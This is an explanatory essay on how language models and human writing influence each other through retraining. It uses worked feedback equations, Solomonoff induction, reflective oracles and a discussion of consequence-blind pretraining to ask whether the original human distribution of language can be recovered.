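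The baseline is also undefined until an analyst chooses what to remove from history. A world without ChatGPT would still have had predictive text and automatic translation, and another company might have released a popular chatbot a few months later.

Finally, people and models together may form a single process that produces the text online. This is hard to deny, and new data about the process arrive every day. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this combination a hybrid semantic system and argue that researchers should study it instead of people or models separately. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes it with variables for human cognition, data quality and model capability. In the paper's simulation, greater reliance on AI can move the system into a worse state with less diversity. This minimal model shows that such a state is possible but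 gives no estimate of its likelihood. A developer can learn to predict the combined process, but the result describes how people and models write together, which is not what H was meant to be.

### Language has always changed

One reply is that nothing has been lost, because H was never fixed. People adopted and dropped words long before computers existed, so any corpus was out of date by the time someone had trained a model on it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) attributes half of the problem of model collapse to such changes in the world, and the other half to copies losing part of what they copy. A model that reproduced the archive perfectly would avoid the loss but would still be out of date.

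The reply is right that H was never fixed, but ordinary change still leaves the learner with a well-defined task. Suppose the share of people who use a slang word rises by one percentage point a year, whatever any model does. If a developer retrains every year with λ = 0.25, the model ends up 1/(1 − λ), or about 1.33, points behind. The lag then stays constant, and every developer is following the same target.

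If the change in human language depends on the model, two developers who deploy different models will face different human language afterwards. The distribution the next model should match then depends on which models people will be using.

Even this dependence has precedents. A dictionary's editors study how people use words, and their readers then adjust their usage to the dictionary. Liapis and Panagopoulos accept that print, dictionaries and schools shaped language in earlier times, and they claim only that the combination of five features is new:

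- Language models produce new wording instead of retrieving existing text.
- They offer it while a person is still working out what to say.
- They operate fast enough to affect many fields at once.
- A few companies supply most of the suggestions.
- Users cannot see the choices of data and training that shaped those suggestions.

The concentration of language models among a few suppliers matters most for retraining, because it pushes many people's language in the same direction and those suppliers then train their models on that language.

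### When people and models move together

How much of the original human distribution survives depends on whether people keep the habits they pick up from language models. A small calculation illustrates the difference, using assumed numbers. It does not come from any published study.

Suppose that people use a certain phrasing in 20% of the places where it would fit, and that the first model uses it in 60%. A quarter of each new corpus comes from the current model (λ = 0.25), so the next model is

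Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)Hₜ + λPₜ.

In each round, people also move a fraction k = 0.05 towards the model. If they keep returning to a fixed base H₀, for example because they still learn most of their language from older people and books, then only the current model pulls them away from it:

Hₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)H₀ + kPₜ.

If they keep each shift, the next one starts where the last one ended:

Hₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)Hₜ + kPₜ.

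| Round | People who return to their base | Their model | People who keep each shift | Their model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 22% | 30% | 22% | 30% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 24% | 22.4% | 24% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 21.4% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

With a fixed base, retraining still finds the original human rate, even though no corpus after the first ever contains purely unaffected human text. When people keep each shift, the two sides meet at a different value. The gap between them shrinks to λ − k, or 20%, of its previous size each round, while the quantity (1 − λ)H + kP stays constant. Both therefore settle at a blend in which the first model's distribution has the weight

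k / (k + 1 − λ) = 0.05/0.80 = 6.25%.

The first model's influence decays to zero in Hardt's equation, where H is fixed, but here 6.25% of it is permanent. A developer who looked only at the final corpus would see a model that matches human text perfectly, and no sign that people once used the phrasing less.

The result depends on the feedback strength k, which nobody has measured well. The rise of "delve" in podcasts suggested a value of roughly 0.01. At that value, the first model would keep a weight of 1.3%, and usage would settle at about 20.5%. If people moved away from the model instead, with k = −0.05, people and the model would both settle at about 17%, below the original human rate.

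Round 1 is identical in both cases, so a single comparison of human language before and after a release cannot distinguish them. A researcher would need unaided text from at least two rounds, and even then an unrelated two-point change in the second round would be enough to hide the difference.

Preference training makes lasting habits matter more. Suppose it adds the same 8 points to each new model's use of the phrasing. If people keep their shifts, the model's lead over them settles at 8/0.80, or 10 points. People move 5% of that lead each round, which is half a point, or 6.25% of the offset. Their usage reaches about 27% after ten rounds and 32% after twenty, though the drift would eventually have to slow because usage can't exceed 100%. If people return to their base instead, their usage settles at 20.6%.

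Assuming a constant offset is pessimistic, because a habit can disappear in later models, as the overuse of "delve" did. But even a small offset can add up if several generations of models share it and nobody notices.

Developers could respond by adding text from the archive to every corpus. Suppose a tenth of each corpus dates from before the first model, people keep their shifts, and preference training adds no offset. Both sides then eventually return to 20%, but halving the remaining difference takes about 113 rounds. Adding this text would also counteract changes that people had made for their own reasons, because the archive provides no way to tell them apart from changes caused by models.

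### How a temporary habit becomes permanent

Liapis and Panagopoulos describe one way that shifts could become permanent, called recursive semantic normalization. Machine-generated wording enters human practice and, through repeated reuse, correction or adoption by institutions, helps stabilise or change how people express things. People must take up a model's suggestion for it to have any effect, and keep it in circulation for the effect to last.

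They give the example of a school whose teachers use model-written phrases in their feedback and then add them to the official marking criteria. Anyone who writes differently may lose marks, so students learn to expect and use the phrases. By then the wording is a norm, even if nobody remembers where it came from. In the calculation above, rules like these would turn a temporary shift into a lasting one.

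The example is hypothetical, and Liapis and Panagopoulos report no systematic evidence that machine-derived wording has become a norm in this way. They find substantial evidence that word frequencies have changed, but none yet that the concepts people use have changed. Their paper provides a framework for finding such effects but does not measure them.

The social loop can run without retraining. A person picks up a phrase from a model, colleagues copy it, and the phrase spreads while the model stays the same. If the first model in the calculation stays in use, with its usage fixed at 60%, and people keep the shift from each round, their own usage reaches 36% after ten rounds and approaches 60% in the long run. With retraining, it levels off at 22.5%, because the model moves towards people faster than they move towards it. Under these assumptions, halting retraining would increase the models'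 influence on human language.

Liapis and Panagopoulos also point out that people may choose model suggestions that match what they would have written anyway. Word frequencies then stay the same while models supply a growing share of the wording. Stable frequencies therefore don't prove that human language is independent of models. If people have come to rely on these suggestions, a change in the models could later change the language.

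### What could hold human language in place

Hardt's theory is the most developed case for a fixed source that survives strong feedback. His conclusion gives an example in which clicks depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on an item's quality. With suitable regularization or normalization, retraining still comes to follow quality. The calculation above behaves similarly when people return to a base. Even if they took 90% of their usage from the model and 10% from the base, both the people and the model would return to 20%, although the remaining difference would take about 15 rounds to halve. Whether something stays fixed matters more for the final result than how strongly the model influences people.

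But Hardt assumes a fixed source and does not show that human language has one. He also analyzes changing environments. If the environment eventually settles, retraining settles too, as long as feedback is weak enough relative to the penalty. If the environment repeats in a regular cycle, the model follows a matching cycle. If the environment varies without any pattern, retraining may have no single stable point.

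A fixed source is easier to identify for facts than for style. In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model of belief, people try to estimate an unknown number. In simulations, the group's beliefs moved towards the true number when mutual trust was 10% below the critical level. When trust was 10% above that level, all 15 runs converged on a false number.

In this model the true number stays the same, and people can return to it if they trust their own measurements enough. The boiling point of water is also fixed, and anyone can measure it again. But the only standard for how often members of a community should say "delve" is how people speak, which the models may have changed. A developer therefore has more reason to expect retraining to recover facts than to expect it to recover the phrasing people would have used without the models.

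### What an ideal predictor could learn

A more powerful learner might cope with all these changes. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal one, now called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data. It works as follows:

1. Each possible process μ receives a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A process that needs ten more bits starts with 1/1,024 of the weight.
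2. After each observation, the predictor multiplies every weight by the probability that the process gave to what actually happened.
3. It predicts the next observation with the weighted average of all the processes.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this method converges quickly. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the result as a limit on the total squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, added up over an endless sequence. The expected total is less than

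K(μ) × ln 2 + a constant.

If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the first term is about 693. Ignoring the constant, the prediction can be wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 69,300 times on average, however long the sequence. A program that describes how billions of people write would be far longer, so the limit could exceed the size of any real corpus.

The theorem does not require the process to stay the same. The *Treatise* explains that a sudden change makes the true process longer to describe, which loosens the limit but does not remove it. In principle, then, neither ordinary language change nor a change that began when companies released chatbots is an obstacle.

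The theorem requires the true process to be among those the predictor considers. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls this the "essential assumption". For Solomonoff's method, the assumption means some computer program could produce the true probabilities. The *Treatise* regards this as a weak requirement, because every physical system we know of seems to be computable. The requirement may not be strictly necessary, since *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the method may also converge on some processes that no program can compute.

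The ideal predictor could learn to predict the combined stream of text from people and the models released so far. Each of these models is a finite program that uses random numbers, so if human writing is computable, the combined stream is too. But the predictor would predict the next word whether a person or a model wrote it, so its accuracy would not show that it had found a human generator.

It also would not necessarily learn who wrote what. As in the word-frequency example, writers who have changed, mixed with a little machine text, can produce the same counts as unchanged writers mixed with more of it. If two such explanations give every possible text the same probability, each observation multiplies their weights by the same number, so only the preference for short programs can favor one over the other. An explanation that is ten bits shorter starts out 1,024 times as probable as the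 other and remains so after a trillion words.

The guarantee also covers only the history that actually happens. A company may want to know how people would write after it released one model instead of another, but only one of those releases happens. The predictor could learn to forecast the company's decision and what follows from it. The theorem doesn't ensure that the predictor would be right about the other release, or about a world in which nobody released any models.

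### A predictor inside the process it predicts

No program can exactly compute Solomonoff's ideal predictor. If people start using it and responding to its output, the process that produces their text may no longer be computable either, in which case the convergence theorem does not apply.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) addresses the related problem of programs predicting each other. If two programs simulate each other, neither finishes. A program could also receive a prediction of its own output and then output the opposite, so any definite prediction would be wrong.

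The paper's solution is a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that programs can query about the output of other programs that use the same oracle. In borderline cases the oracle may answer at random, so the contrary program outputs 1 half the time and a forecast of 50% is correct. The paper proves that such oracles exist, but a developer could not run one as software. Like the self-consistent forecasts of 1954, they show that a correct prediction can exist, but they don't provide a practical way to find it.

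In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use these oracles to design ideal learners that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. A learner's predictions converge if its hypotheses include the true joint process of the learner and its environment, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because the learner must be able to describe itself, but the ideal learners meet it by using reflective oracles.

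Feedback therefore does not make the combined process unlearnable in principle. But that process includes the learner's own behaviour, so learning it would not show how people would write without the learner's influence.

These results also do not carry over directly to real language models. Solomonoff's method has two common defences. One is that different versions of the predictor agree once they have seen enough data, even though their starting weights depend on the choice of programming language. The other is that computable approximations exist, even though the predictor itself is not computable. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these defences conflict, because the approximations do not always converge. A trained neural network is at best a rough approximation, so developers cannot rely on the theorem to hold for it.

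### Training that ignores its own consequences

The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes pretraining on human text as consequence-blind, meaning that training does not reward a model for taking the effects of its predictions into account, because the text already exists and the model's output cannot change it.

A comment on the post illustrates this with pairs of numbers. When the first number is 0, the second is always 0, but when the first is 1, the second is hard to predict. A model that could choose the first number would make its task easier by always choosing 0. Training does not reward this, because it compares each prediction with the number in the data.

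According to the post, this argument partly fails when models train on text that models wrote or influenced, because it is unclear what a model should output when it is predicting itself. For example, if a corpus contains many chatbot replies, the right continuation of such a reply is whatever a chatbot would write, and the new model is about to become that chatbot. The post is a small example, since its author supplied the ideas but had GPT-4 write most of the text and chose among the versions it produced.

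During a single training run, the corpus is fixed and the new model has not yet influenced anyone. The text depends on earlier models rather than the one being trained, so ordinary retraining does not reward a model for making people more predictable.

Developers could introduce such a reward when they choose between models. Suppose a company releases two models to different groups of users and keeps the one that better predicts what its own users write afterwards. A model whose phrases people readily copy would have an advantage, even if it had learned no more about how people wrote before. The company would be selecting for models that change the text they are meant to predict, which is how optimal models can differ from stable ones.

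According to the post, even if all model-generated text were excluded from training, a model could still detect that its own output differs from the human text it learned from.
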